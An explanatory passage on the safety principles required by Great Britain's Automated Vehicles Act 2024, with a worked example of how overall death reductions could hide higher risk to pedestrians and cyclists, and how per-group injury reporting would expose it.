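In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles for assessing whether vehicles can drive themselves safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. In June 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain, and it planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. The Act sets no rule for weighing one person's safety against another's and leaves any such rule to the statement.

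A test of overall safety could permit a heavy weight for passengers. Suppose that automated cars cut annual road deaths in a region from 1,000 to 750, but that deaths inside vehicles fall from 700 to 400 while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rise from 300 to 350. The cars would pass the overall test but fail the European expert group's first recommendation, that no category of road user should face more risk than under conventional driving. A regulator could apply that recommendation without seeing the weights, as long as companies had to report injuries separately for each group.
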